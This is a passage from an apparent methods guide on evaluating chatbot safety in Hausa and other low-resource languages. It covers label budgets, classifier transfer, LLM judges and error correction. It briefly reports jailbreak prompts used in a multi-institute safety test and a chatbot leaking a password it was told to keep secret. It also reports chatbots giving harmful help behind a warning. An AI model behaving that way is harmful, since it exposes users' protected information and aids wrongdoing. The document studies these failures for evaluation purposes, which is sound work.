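| **Italian** | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 200 labels. In Italian without English data, going from 20 labels to 200 added 30 points, and going from 200 to 2,000 added 8. The English stage helped most when there were few target-language labels, adding 18 points in Spanish at 20 labels and one point at 2,000. In Portuguese, XLM-T with English data and 100 labels did as well as a Portuguese-only model with 300, so the English data replaced about 200 Portuguese labels.

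Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, tested an alternative in five languages with few labels. They first trained models on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. This worked much better than fine-tuning directly on the target language, but it beat first training on English hate speech only when the English data didn't match the type of text being tested. An evaluator should therefore look for English data that resembles her own material, which means labelled chatbot answers rather than tweets or prompts.

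### Working through the Spanish curve

Röttger and colleagues fitted a line to the scores for each kind of model. Two of the lines for Spanish are

English data first: F1 = 0.5543 + 0.0363 ln *N*

Spanish-only model: F1 = 0.2879 + 0.0792 ln *N*

where *N* is the number of Spanish labels and ln is the natural logarithm. The Spanish-only model had its pretraining in Spanish and no English stage.

At *N* = 200, ln *N* is 5.30, so the lines give about 0.75 with English data first and 0.71 for the Spanish-only model. The Spanish-only line is steeper and eventually catches up. The lines cross where

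ln *N* = (0.5543 − 0.2879) / (0.0792 − 0.0363) = 6.21

which is at about 500 labels. In the actual averages, the Spanish-only model caught up sooner. It was behind at 200 labels (0.72 against 0.75) and slightly ahead at 300 (0.77 against 0.76).

Because the formula uses a logarithm, each doubling of *N* adds the same amount, about 2.5 points when English data comes first. The next 100 labels therefore add 2.5 points for an evaluator who has 100 labels, but only 0.7 for one who has 500 and 0.3 for one who has 1,000. Gaining one point takes about 32% more labels, which at $1.80 a label costs roughly $115 for an evaluator who has 200 labels and $1,140 for one who has 2,000.

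The lines are reliable only within the range of the experiment, and even there they are imperfect. The first number in each formula is the expected score with one target-language label, because ln *N* is zero when *N* is 1. Röttger and colleagues interpret it as the expected score with no target-language labels, but the logarithm of zero is undefined. Their smallest sample had 10 labels, so the lines can't show how well zero-shot transfer works.

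At the other end, the Spanish-only line predicts 0.89 at 2,000 labels, where the observed average was 0.84, and it would exceed a perfect score at about 8,000. Some of the other published lines seem wrong. The Italian-only line gives 0.60 at 2,000 labels, although that model scored 0.79. It fits the Hindi-only model, which scored 0.60, so the researchers may have mixed up the rows.

### Why 200 tweets are not 200 chatbot answers

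These results don't show that 200 Hausa labels are enough, because *N* leaves out some of the labels that the experiment used. For each language except Arabic, Röttger and colleagues set aside 500 labelled tweets for development and 2,000 for testing (300 and 1,000 in Arabic). They fine-tuned each model for five passes through the target-language data and kept the version that did best on the development tweets. A Spanish model with "20 labels" therefore relied on 520, not counting the 2,000 used for testing.

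Hateful tweets were also far more common in the samples than unsafe answers normally are among a chatbot's answers. About 41.5% of the Spanish tweets were hateful, so 200 random labels included about 83 hateful examples. If 8% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, 200 random labels would include only about 16 unsafe examples, and the evaluator would need to label over 1,000 answers to get 83.

The Hindi results suggest that even 300 labels can be too few when hateful examples are rare. Only 12.3% of the Hindi tweets were hateful, so a sample of 300 contained about 37 of them. Without English data, XLM-T scored 0.47 at every sample size from 10 to 300, which is about what a classifier gets on this dataset by calling every tweet harmless.

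Developers of safety classifiers have the same problem with real data. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a version of Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on 16,267 samples of local text. Only 7.18% of these, about 1,170, were positive, so 100 chosen at random would include about seven positives.

For training, the evaluator can avoid much of this waste by choosing which answers to label. Suppose she has 1,000 answers, of which 80 are unsafe, and a zero-shot grader that catches 70% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It flags 56 unsafe answers and 92 safe ones. If speakers label those 148 answers, she gets 56 unsafe examples, compared with about 12 from a random 148. But this set would leave out the 24 unsafe answers that the grader missed, which are the most useful for training it, so she should add some answers that a different grader flagged and some that no grader flagged. Röttger and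 colleagues expected deliberate selection to beat their random samples, but did not test this.

### When more labels made a classifier worse

More labels can also do harm if they are all of one kind. Röttger and colleagues gave every model a second test, Multilingual HateCheck, which has about 3,000 cases in each language. The cases cover hate against seven groups, along with harmless statements that are easy to mistake for hate.

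One Arabic model was first trained on English tweets from a different dataset. As the number of Arabic labels increased from 10 to 2,000, its score on tweets from the Arabic dataset rose from 0.61 to 0.70. Its score on HateCheck fell from 0.51 to 0.26, close to the 0.23 that a classifier gets by labelling everything harmless. An evaluator who tested the model only on the Arabic dataset would think the extra labels were worth buying.

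Röttger and colleagues blame the way the tweets were collected. The Arabic tweets came from searches for keywords connected with hate between Islamic sects, and the Hindi tweets came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. These two datasets also had the lowest shares of hateful tweets, which may also have contributed, since the models drifted towards classifying everything as harmless. Hindi models got worse on HateCheck too. In Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, extra labels did little harm to models first fine-tuned on English, but they barely improved performance on HateCheck.

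The choice of English data made a much bigger difference on this test. With 20 Spanish labels, XLM-T scored 0.83 when its English data came from the collection written to be hard for classifiers, and 0.60 or less when it came from either of the other two datasets. HateCheck also consists of deliberately difficult cases, so it may favour models trained on that collection. On ordinary tweets in the four other languages, a dataset of English tweets generally gave better results when there were few target-language labels.

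A Hausa evaluator could make the same mistake by labelling only 200 answers to questions about fraud. The grader might get better at judging fraud and worse at judging medical advice, and a test on more fraud answers wouldn't reveal the problem. The answers she labels should respond to both translated and local prompts, cover many subjects, and preferably come from more than one chatbot.

### Where native labels are hardest to replace

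Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, offer some guidance on which labels to buy. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested each resulting model on all 14. Training on the target language was usually best. For example, a model trained on English scored 78 out of 100 in French, while one trained on French scored 94. But a large dataset in a related language sometimes did as well as target-language labels. A model trained on 9,000 Urdu examples scored 85 in Hindi, the same as one trained on about 4,200 Hindi examples.

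The researchers also read examples that the models got right and wrong. Models detected open insults and threats well even when they were trained on an unrelated language. A model trained on Spanish caught crude abuse of feminists in Chinese, but missed a remark that disparaged women by referring to a Tang emperor whose reputation the Yang family had ruined. Models trained on Urdu missed Bengali sarcasm that a Bengali-trained model caught. These are selected examples, so they only suggest a pattern, but they agree with the earlier finding that graders have trouble with local taboos. The evaluator should use her training labels for answers whose danger depends on local knowledge, such as the name of a poisonous plant, since a grader trained on English probably recognises bomb instructions already.

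Labels from many other languages are a poor substitute for labels in the target language. When Bokaei and colleagues pooled the training data of all 14 languages, the score in Persian fell from 80 to 64, and scores in Malay and Bengali fell by 16 and 13 points. Persian supplied only about 2,000 of the examples, so the other languages may have outweighed it. But Persian still scored only 67 when every language supplied 2,000 examples, so there must be another reason, perhaps that the datasets use different definitions of hate.

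Pooling only languages that had transferred well to one another raised scores by about 3 points on average, but the researchers chose those groups using results on the same tests. They also cite Ghorbanpour and colleagues, who improved results in low-resource languages by retrieving the most similar labelled examples. For an evaluator with 20,000 English examples and 150 Hausa ones, training on English first and then on the target language, as Röttger and colleagues did, is safer than pooling all the examples.

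### What recent safety classifiers add

Developers of recent multilingual safety classifiers have used very different amounts of data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a classifier for Southeast Asian languages fine-tuned on 266,000 prompts. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ConsistentGuard from 1,000 labelled English examples.

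The researchers had DeepSeek V3 write out the reasoning behind each English label, then trained a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, to reason in the same way. They then translated the examples into five languages and trained the model to prefer its successful reasoning in one language over its failed reasoning in another. On the ToxicChat benchmark, which they machine-translated, the model's macro F1 was 84.3 in English and 73.6 in Bengali. GuardReasoner, a similar classifier trained on 127,600 examples, scored almost the same, with 84.2 and 73.9.

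More English labels therefore don't seem likely to raise the Bengali score much. Translated examples didn't help much either, since the cross-lingual stage raised the score by less than a point. The two classifiers start from different base models, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, Chen and colleagues used no labels from Bengali speakers in training, so their results don't show how much of the 11-point gap native labels would close.

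*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on local data. It describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses to filter chatbot inputs and outputs. The classifier feeds vectors from a commercial OpenAI model into a small network, which the developers can retrain in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. Its 26,207 training texts are mostly comments from Singaporean forums, in English mixed with some Chinese, Malay and other local words. When Tan and colleagues trained the network on local comments alone, the average F1 was 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for both.

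This large difference comes mainly from local subjects and slang, rather than from using native instead of translated labels, because most of the local comments are in Singaporean English. Much of the test text was also local, which favours local training data. Language models, rather than people, labelled the training texts. Tan and colleagues had six people and six language models label the same material, chose the three models that agreed best with the people, and kept only texts on which all three gave the same verdict. Using a few human labels to choose the models is a cheap way to get many more labels, as long as the models are competent in the language.

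The results in Tamil show the limits of this approach. LionGuard 2's training set contains hardly any text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. On 391 test cases that native speakers wrote in these languages, many of them deliberately tricky, its weighted F1 was 85.0 in Chinese, 81.4 in Malay and 41.1 in Tamil. It classified only 40.7% of the Tamil cases correctly, while labelling them all unsafe would have been correct for 66.7%. Local knowledge learned from Singaporean English was apparently enough for Chinese and Malay, but not for a language that the underlying vectors represent poorly.

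Training on machine translations can lower performance. On one Tamil benchmark, a model trained on local English comments scored 50.9, and adding Malay and Tamil translations of those comments to the training data lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini, which produced the translations, lost the comments' toxicity or misinterpreted their context. An evaluator who trains a Hausa grader on translations should therefore also test a version trained without them.

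Several findings from hate speech detection probably carry over to judging chatbot answers. Each extra label should help less as the number of labels grows, because new examples increasingly repeat what the grader has already learned. Training on English first should also help. Narrow training data should be at least as harmful as it is in hate speech detection, because the grader has to cover topics as different as fraud and self-harm.

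The figure of 200 labels is much less likely to carry over. The five target languages that Röttger and colleagues used all have far more text than Hausa, and the tweets in their data were much shorter than a typical chatbot answer. If the encoder represents Hausa poorly, a grader may need more labels to reach the same score, or level off at a lower one. Tan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues don't report how their scores change with the number of native labels, so the evaluator can't take a better figure from them. She can draw her own rough curve by training on 50, 100 and 150 labels, and stop buying labels when the gains become small.

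### Why the English score is a bad guide to the best version

An evaluator who buys no training labels still needs some native labels to choose a grader. Developers save several versions of a model during fine-tuning and may repeat the process from different random starting points. If they have only English labels, they usually keep the version that scores best in English.

Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, showed how unreliable this is. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, an older encoder similar to XLM-R, to sort documents by topic, repeating the training ten times on the same English data. From each run they kept the version that did best in English. The ten versions' accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 97.7% in English, but from 63.4% to 78.4% in French.

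Keung and colleagues also compared pairs of versions of the model to see whether the one that was better in English was also better in another language. On natural language inference, it was better in Swahili 44% of the time and in Turkish 35%, both below the 50% expected by chance. Choosing with labelled development data in the target language gave the better version 87% of the time for Swahili and 85% for Turkish. They think the model loses some of what it learned about other languages in pretraining as it adapts to the English examples.

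The problem may be smaller with newer encoders. The same researchers compared published results for XLM-R Large on the second task and found differences of at most 2.7 points in any language. But forgetting would do the most damage in safety classifiers for low-resource languages, and the evaluator can't detect it from English scores. If she has no native labels to spare, she can translate some labelled English answers into Hausa and compare the versions on those. This won't show whether a version can recognise local harms, but it should expose one that has forgotten much of its Hausa.

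About 100 native labels are enough to reject a version as bad as the worst French one. They aren't enough to distinguish versions that are two points apart, so she shouldn't compare dozens of versions and trust the winner, because its top score would be partly luck.

### A way to divide 500 labels

Suppose the evaluator can afford 500 labels, or about $900 at the earlier rate. She might divide them like this:

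| Purpose | Labels | Which answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a grader** | 100 | Half at random, half that at least one grader flagged |
| **Training** | 150 | Mostly answers that a grader flagged or that two graders disagree about, on many subjects |
| **Checking** | 250 | A random sample of the answers in the evaluation |

No prompt should appear in more than one of the three sets. Two answers to the same prompt can be nearly identical, so training a grader on one would inflate its score on the other.

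She should first buy the 100 labels for choosing a grader and use them to compare the graders she already has, such as translate-test and a zero-shot classifier. If one of them does well, she can skip training and use the other 400 labels for checking. Otherwise, she should buy the training labels, fine-tune a grader already trained on English answers, and keep the new version only if it does better on the 100. She could also add a free training stage using AfriGuard's Hausa training prompts, although their labels are for prompts rather than answers.

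The checking labels come last, and she should not change the grader after seeing them. If she tries five more versions and keeps the one that does best on the 250 checking labels, the grader will look better than it is. These labels also have to come from a random sample of answers, because her later estimate of the unsafe-response rate depends on it. Flagged answers are useful for training because far more of them than usual are unsafe, but for the same reason they don't represent the full set of answers.

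This split gives checking the most labels because a good estimate of the grader's errors is worth more than a somewhat better grader. Moving 100 labels from checking to training would raise F1 by about 2 points on the Spanish line with English data first, but it would also widen the margin of error on everything she measures with the checking set by about 29%. Even 250 random labels would include only about 20 unsafe answers if the true rate is 8%, so she can move few of them to training. With only 100 labels in total, she should probably use them all for checking and accept an existing grader. With 2,000, she could increase the training set from 150 to 600, which would add about 5 points on the Spanish line, and still have more than 1,000 for checking.

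When the developer releases a new version of the chatbot, she will need a new checking set, but she can then add the 250 old checking labels to the training data.

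## Using a general language model as the judge

The evaluator can also use a general language model as the judge instead of training a classifier. She gives the model her safety policy, a prompt and the chatbot's answer, and asks whether the answer breaks the policy. If the policy changes, she edits the instructions and runs the judge again, whereas a classifier might need new training data. A judge can also read a long Hausa answer in one piece, while XLM-R can read only 512 tokens at a time.

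This is still zero-shot transfer, since nobody has given the judge any Hausa verdicts. The judge has to apply a policy, usually written in English, to a Hausa answer, using whatever connection between the two languages it formed in pretraining. It may misread the answer, or understand it but fail to recognise that one of the policy's rules covers it. In tests by Abdullahi and colleagues, strong general models made more mistakes on African-language dialogues than on English ones.

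The evaluator has to choose a model, the language of the instructions, and whether to ask for a yes-or-no verdict or a grade. She also has to decide whether one judge is enough.

### How much the verdict depends on the language

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when only the language of a text changes. It used five datasets, each with matching items in several languages, covering 25 languages in total. The tasks were answering questions, solving maths problems, summarising, translating and continuing a dialogue. Five models judged the datasets' reference answers, first as correct or incorrect and then on a scale from 1 to 5. The instructions were in English and named the language of the text.

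The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. Here each *language* counts as a rater. A model scores 1 if it gives every item the same verdict in all languages, and about 0 if its verdicts match no more often than chance would produce. Fu and Liu put the average at about 0.3, with particularly poor results in low-resource languages. The values in their main table average somewhat less, 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. These are the averages for each model over the five tasks:

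| | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| **Qwen2.5 72B** | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| **Aya Expanse 32B** | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Fu and Liu conclude that neither larger size nor multilingual training directly improves consistency. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, did no better than Qwen2.5. But Aya has fewer than half as many parameters, so its training may have made up for its size. A comparison of five unrelated models can't separate the effects of training and size. The choice of model clearly mattered, since GPT-4o's average was twice that of GPT-3.5.

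Yes-or-no verdicts were more consistent than grades in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and task. This is partly because the measure, Fleiss' kappa, treats grades of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as grades of 1 and 5. The evaluator needs yes-or-no verdicts anyway to calculate an unsafe-response rate. Grades are mainly useful for finding borderline answers that a person should read.

### Why a low kappa can be misleading

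The low kappa of 0.3 is hard to interpret here because all the reference answers were correct. A good judge accepts nearly all of them, so its verdicts would mostly match across languages by chance alone. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) warn in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* that Fleiss' kappa falls towards zero on such one-sided data even when the verdicts usually agree.

The published figures allow a rough check. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reference answers in the question-answering task, so two verdicts picked at random in that proportion would match 95.4% of the time. Its kappa was 0.14, which means that the actual agreement between two languages was about

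0.954 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.954) ≈ 0.96

or 96%. The highest kappa in the study, 0.54, belongs to GPT-4o on summaries. It accepted only 66% of those, and the same calculation gives an agreement of 79%. The judge with the much lower kappa therefore changed its verdict far less often.

Some of the inconsistency is real, however. On the maths problems, Llama 3.3 accepted 64% of the correct solutions. Its verdicts in two languages agreed only 59% of the time, compared with 54% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.10.

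### Consistency is not agreement with people

Consistency across languages does not show that a judge is accurate. A judge that passed every answer would be perfectly consistent, and so would one that missed the same danger in both Hausa and English, as may well happen if it has never encountered the name of a local poison. The evaluator needs a judge that agrees with fluent Hausa speakers, and Fu and Liu did not measure this. Because they used only correct answers, they could observe wrongly rejected answers but not wrongly accepted ones, which in a safety evaluation are the unsafe answers that the judge misses.

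Consistency is still worth measuring, because it requires no Hausa labels. Suppose the evaluator has English answers that people have labelled, and the judge is wrong about 5% of them. She translates them into Hausa, and the judge changes its verdict on 12%. If the translations keep the meaning, the correct verdict is the same in both languages. The Hausa verdict is then wrong if the judge was right in English and changed its verdict, or was wrong in English and kept it. The error rate in Hausa must therefore lie between

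12% − 5% = 7% and 12% + 5% = 17%

A judge that changes its verdict on 30% of the answers when they are translated from English into Hausa would be wrong on at least 25% of the Hausa versions, and the evaluator could reject it without paying a Hausa reader. A low rate of changed verdicts is less informative, because translated English answers leave out local harms.

### Choosing the language of the instructions

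In a study published in October 2026, Mehrabi and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting a judge, such as adding sample verdicts, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or telling the model to act as an expert evaluator. They tested these on four open models across 27 languages and four tasks, and collected about 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5. Hausa and Swahili were the only languages included in all four tasks. As in Fu and Liu's study, most of the texts were human-written references, so a low score usually means the judge was wrong.

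The choice of model explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of prompt explained 1.2%. A further 5.6% came from particular combinations of the two, because a prompt that raised one model's scores could lower another's. This was clearest when the researchers replaced a plain English prompt with instructions in the language of the text. The table shows how much the average score changed.

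| | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hausa** | −1.56 | +1.19 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| **Swahili** | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| **Yoruba** | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| **Spanish** | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |

For Hausa, the language of the instructions changed the scores of two of the four models by more than a full point each, in opposite directions. The average over all four fell by only about 0.1, which understates the effect.

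Gemma's improvement was even larger in Spanish, so it is probably not specific to African languages. Gemma gave unusually low scores with the plain English prompt, including an average of 2.29 for answers to questions, and most other prompts also raised them. Native speakers checked only some of the translated instructions, so clumsy Hausa may have contributed to Aya's fall. But all four models received the same instructions, so bad translation alone can't explain why Gemma's scores rose.

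Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of translations in African languages. The correlation was 0.46 for Gemma and 0.22 for Aya with instructions in the target language, and 0.41 and 0.33 with English instructions. Translating each text into English before judging gave correlations of only 0.24 to 0.33. This last result may not apply to safety, because a second translation can hide the errors that a judge of translations is looking for, whereas dangerous advice is often still recognisable after translation.

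Step-by-step reasoning produced the most stable scores across languages but not the best agreement with people, which is another reason not to choose a judge by its consistency alone. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that developers should check the combination of judge and prompt in each language, particularly where the results affect content moderation. None of their tasks was about safety, so the evaluator can't use their results to choose a prompt for Hausa. She could start with English instructions, which worked better for most of the graders that Abdullahi and colleagues tested, and also try a Hausa version that a native speaker has checked.

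### Whether to use several judges

Fu and Liu report that combining several judges improved consistency. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges each catch 70% of unsafe answers and their errors are independent, the majority verdict catches

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78%. If all three miss the same answers, the majority still catches only 70%. Models trained on much the same web text probably share many gaps in their knowledge of Hausa, so the real gain is likely to be smaller than the calculation suggests. Even so, a second judge is cheap.

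### The safety institutes' test in ten languages

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge safety and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. It describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The results came out in January 2026, but the Japanese team dates the work to before February 2025, so current judges may well do better.

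The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, and report over 6,000 newly translated prompts. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which here mostly means tricking a chatbot into ignoring its instructions. A third model, which they don't name, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. After some small checks, they chose this judge for its balance of cost and performance. Annotators at the institutes then reviewed the answers in the languages they knew.

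| | Verdicts on which the judge and the annotators differed |
|---|---|
| **Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili** | 5% or less |
| **Korean** | 6.7% |
| **French** | 8.3% |
| **Farsi** | 8.9% |
| **Mandarin** | 10.6% |
| **Telugu** | 15.0% |
| **Japanese** | 18.9% |

Scarcity of text can't explain this order, because Japanese has far more text than Swahili but a much higher rate of disagreement. Telugu fits the expected pattern better, and some of the Telugu answers were incoherent. In one example, a chatbot was asked about a Japanese man's family but switched into English and wrote about the actress Reese Witherspoon. Neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" describes such an answer well, so the institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise.

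The tests also differed between languages. Canada's institute translated only part of the set into Cantonese and Farsi and left out the jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language tested with them. The chatbots rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One of them gave half its answers entirely in English, and both gave more than 40% entirely in Mandarin. The low disagreement rate in Cantonese is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge reads the language.

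### What the disagreement rate hides

The headline disagreement rates seem to include disagreements about refusals as well as about safety. The French team reports that the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a disagreement rate of 8.3% unless that rate also counts disagreements about refusals. The judge and the annotators disagreed about refusals on 8% of the answers in two of the three datasets. An evaluator measuring the unsafe-response rate doesn't need to know whether a safe answer was a refusal.

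The Japanese team published enough detail to separate the two. Its figures cover 400 answers from each chatbot to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Of the 218 disagreements, 159 were about refusals and only 59 about acceptability. But the 59 were serious:

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers the annotators found unacceptable** | 81 | 30 |
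| **Of these, caught by the judge** | 41 | 11 |
| **Acceptable answers the judge flagged** | 0 | 0 |
| **Unsafe-response rate from the annotators** | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| **Unsafe-response rate from the judge** | 10.3% | 2.8% |

The judge and the annotators agreed on the acceptability of 93% of these answers, but the judge caught only 52 of the 111 unacceptable ones, a sensitivity of 0.47. An evaluator relying on it would have reported about half the true rate of unacceptable answers for the first chatbot and just over a third for the second.

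The annotators could see the judge's verdicts and the names of the chatbots while they worked. This probably made them more likely to agree with the judge, so the procedure may partly explain the absence of false alarms. The Japanese team recommends hiding this information in future.

It also reports that 62% of the answers in this test were in English, even though the prompts were in Japanese. The judge's mistakes therefore can't all come from difficulty reading Japanese.

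### Why the judge missed unsafe answers

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The chatbot mentioned legal and ethical considerations and explained what the test would require. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotator rejected it because it helped the user violate the man's privacy.

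This mistake also occurred in English, so a better grasp of the target language wouldn't fix it. The evaluator could instruct the judge that a warning never makes harmful detail acceptable, and ask it to identify the most dangerous passage before giving a verdict. She would have to test whether this helps.

Other mistakes depended more on the language or the place:

- In Farsi, the judge often failed to recognise a refusal unless it came at the start of the answer. Farsi answers often explained first and declined later, possibly because a blunt refusal can seem impolite.
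- The judge objected to a Farsi story about a hero with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition. It accepted the English version, whose hero is called Caleb.
- In a Farsi answer about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, the chatbot advised talking to the neighbour directly. The judge missed this dangerous advice in an otherwise sensible answer.
- The Cantonese annotator found that the judge ignored regional context and accepted encouragement of wrongdoing as long as the answer gave no detailed steps.

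The French team found a simpler mistake. A chatbot was instructed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could say that it was not "Delta012". The judge decided that the secret was safe, even though the reply contained the password.

These are individual examples, and the institutes don't report how many disagreements each cause accounts for. On a second run, for instance, the judge might have given the Farsi story a different verdict.

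### How far the annotators can settle the question

The judge isn't always wrong when it disagrees with a human annotator. One person annotated all the Farsi answers. The four reviewers of the Korean answers sometimes disagreed significantly, and a reviewer sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading. The French and English annotators gave opposite verdicts on two nearly identical answers about disabling copyright protection, because they disagreed about how much detail makes an answer useful to a wrongdoer.

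The guidelines contributed to this. An answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure was acceptable under them because it included a warning. The Cantonese annotator followed the rule but questioned it. If teams interpreted warnings differently, a judge with fixed standards would agree with some teams more than others. This could account for part of the gap between Japanese and Swahili. The Japanese team also used its own three-level scheme for the AILuminate answers, which makes its results harder to compare with the rest.

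The published results also come from a single run in each language, although the institutes repeated the test in English and Japanese and found the runs consistent enough. The exercise used only one judge and two chatbots, too few to predict how often another judge would disagree in Hausa. However, it shows that a judge can miss most unsafe answers even when its overall agreement is high.

### Better results in four Indian languages

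In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement between a judge and native speakers. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the chatbot's usage policy, a harmful prompt and the answer, and scored the answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Native speakers scored 100 answers in each language by the same rules, without knowing which chatbot had written them.

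When Mondal and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as unsafe, kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.84 in Hindi and 0.81 in Marathi. For Bengali, they report 0.84 in the text but 0.89 in a table. Agreement was perfect in Punjabi. On the full 1-to-5 scale, kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. With only 100 answers, a kappa of 0.84 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the differences between Hindi, Marathi and Bengali mean little.

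The judge was slightly harsher than the annotators. When only scores of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack, the attack success rate based on its scores was 4 to 8 percentage points higher than the rate based on theirs in every language, for example 88% against 80% in Bengali. In the Japanese result, by contrast, the judge was too lenient. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a judge's bias by assuming it always errs in the same direction.

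Several differences may explain why this judge did so well. It is a newer model, and it had a detailed policy and a description of each score. The prompts were all attempts to get harmful help, so the judge didn't have to work out whether a request was innocent. The annotators counted between 49% and 80% of the answers as successful attacks, which also makes a high kappa easier to reach.

If half the answers are unsafe, a judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.92 has a kappa of 0.84, the same as in Hindi. If only 8% are unsafe, its kappa falls to 0.61 and it labels 14.7% of them unsafe. A high kappa on answers to attack prompts therefore doesn't justify using the judge's raw rate for ordinary conversations.

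These results are a good reason to try a recent general model as a judge for Hausa, but they don't replace a test in Hausa.

### How often researchers check their judges

Many researchers use a judge without checking it in the languages they study. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Its search found 650 papers on LLM judges, of which 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings. Of those 49, 33 used a language model to evaluate texts.

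Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human verdicts or other trusted labels in at least one of their languages. Eight reported no check, and two, including Fu and Liu's, examined only consistency. Fewer than 23 checked every language. One of the 23, for instance, built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a check was probably needed least.

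Of the eight papers with no check, three judged text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Three of the four papers the survey lists under safety and toxicity are also among the eight. These three safety papers are about writing replies to hate speech, a rather different task from grading a chatbot's answers, but they suggest that safety work is not automatically more careful. No paper in the survey included Hausa.

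Researchers also depended heavily on a few models. GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers, and 15 papers used judges from only one family. This is risky because models tend to overrate their own text. An evaluator should avoid using a chatbot to judge its own answers, though she may not have many alternatives in a language that few models handle well.

The survey covers only one archive and relies on keywords in titles and abstracts, so its percentages may not hold for the whole field. It also cites two findings relevant to low-resource languages. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in Latin script. Watts and colleagues found that models and people agreed less on answers with culturally specific details.

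Its checklist is a useful guide to what the evaluator should publish with her Hausa results. These are the questions most relevant to her:

- Did she check the judge in each language, and does she say which languages she did not check?
- Did people evaluate at least some of the answers in each language?
- Does she give a margin of error for each language?
- Did she try more than one judge, or a combination of judges?
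- Does she describe how she selected the annotators, what they know about the language and the subject, and how she dealt with their disagreements?

The checklist sets no minimum for the number of labels or the quality of the judge. It also doesn't require separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, so the Japanese judge could have passed such a check with 93% agreement. The evaluator should therefore add a question about how many of the unsafe answers the judge caught.

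She can use the 100 labels set aside for choosing a grader to make a first estimate of a judge's sensitivity. If 30 of the 100 labelled answers are unsafe and the judge catches 14 of them, its sensitivity is probably no higher than about 0.65, even after allowing for chance. Its true sensitivity may well be lower, because half of the 100 are answers that at least one grader flagged, so unsafe answers that every grader missed are underrepresented. She can reject that judge before using any of the labels reserved for checking.

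## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the unsafe-response rate

Once the evaluator has chosen a grader, she can run it on thousands of Hausa answers. The share it flags can differ from the true unsafe-response rate because the grader flags some safe answers and passes some unsafe ones. She can use the native labels she reserved for checking to measure how often each error happens, and then correct the flagged share.

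### How two languages can look equally safe

In this invented example, the same grader judges one chatbot's answers in English and in Hausa.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| **True unsafe-response rate** | 10% | 20% |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **Specificity** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Unsafe answers flagged, as a share of all answers** | 9% | 10% |
| **Safe answers flagged, as a share of all answers** | 4.5% | 4% |
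| **Flagged rate** | 13.5% | 14% |

The chatbot gives unsafe answers twice as often in Hausa, but the grader misses half of them, so the last row alone makes the chatbot look about equally safe in the two languages.

To undo this, start from the two kinds of answer that make up the flagged rate:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

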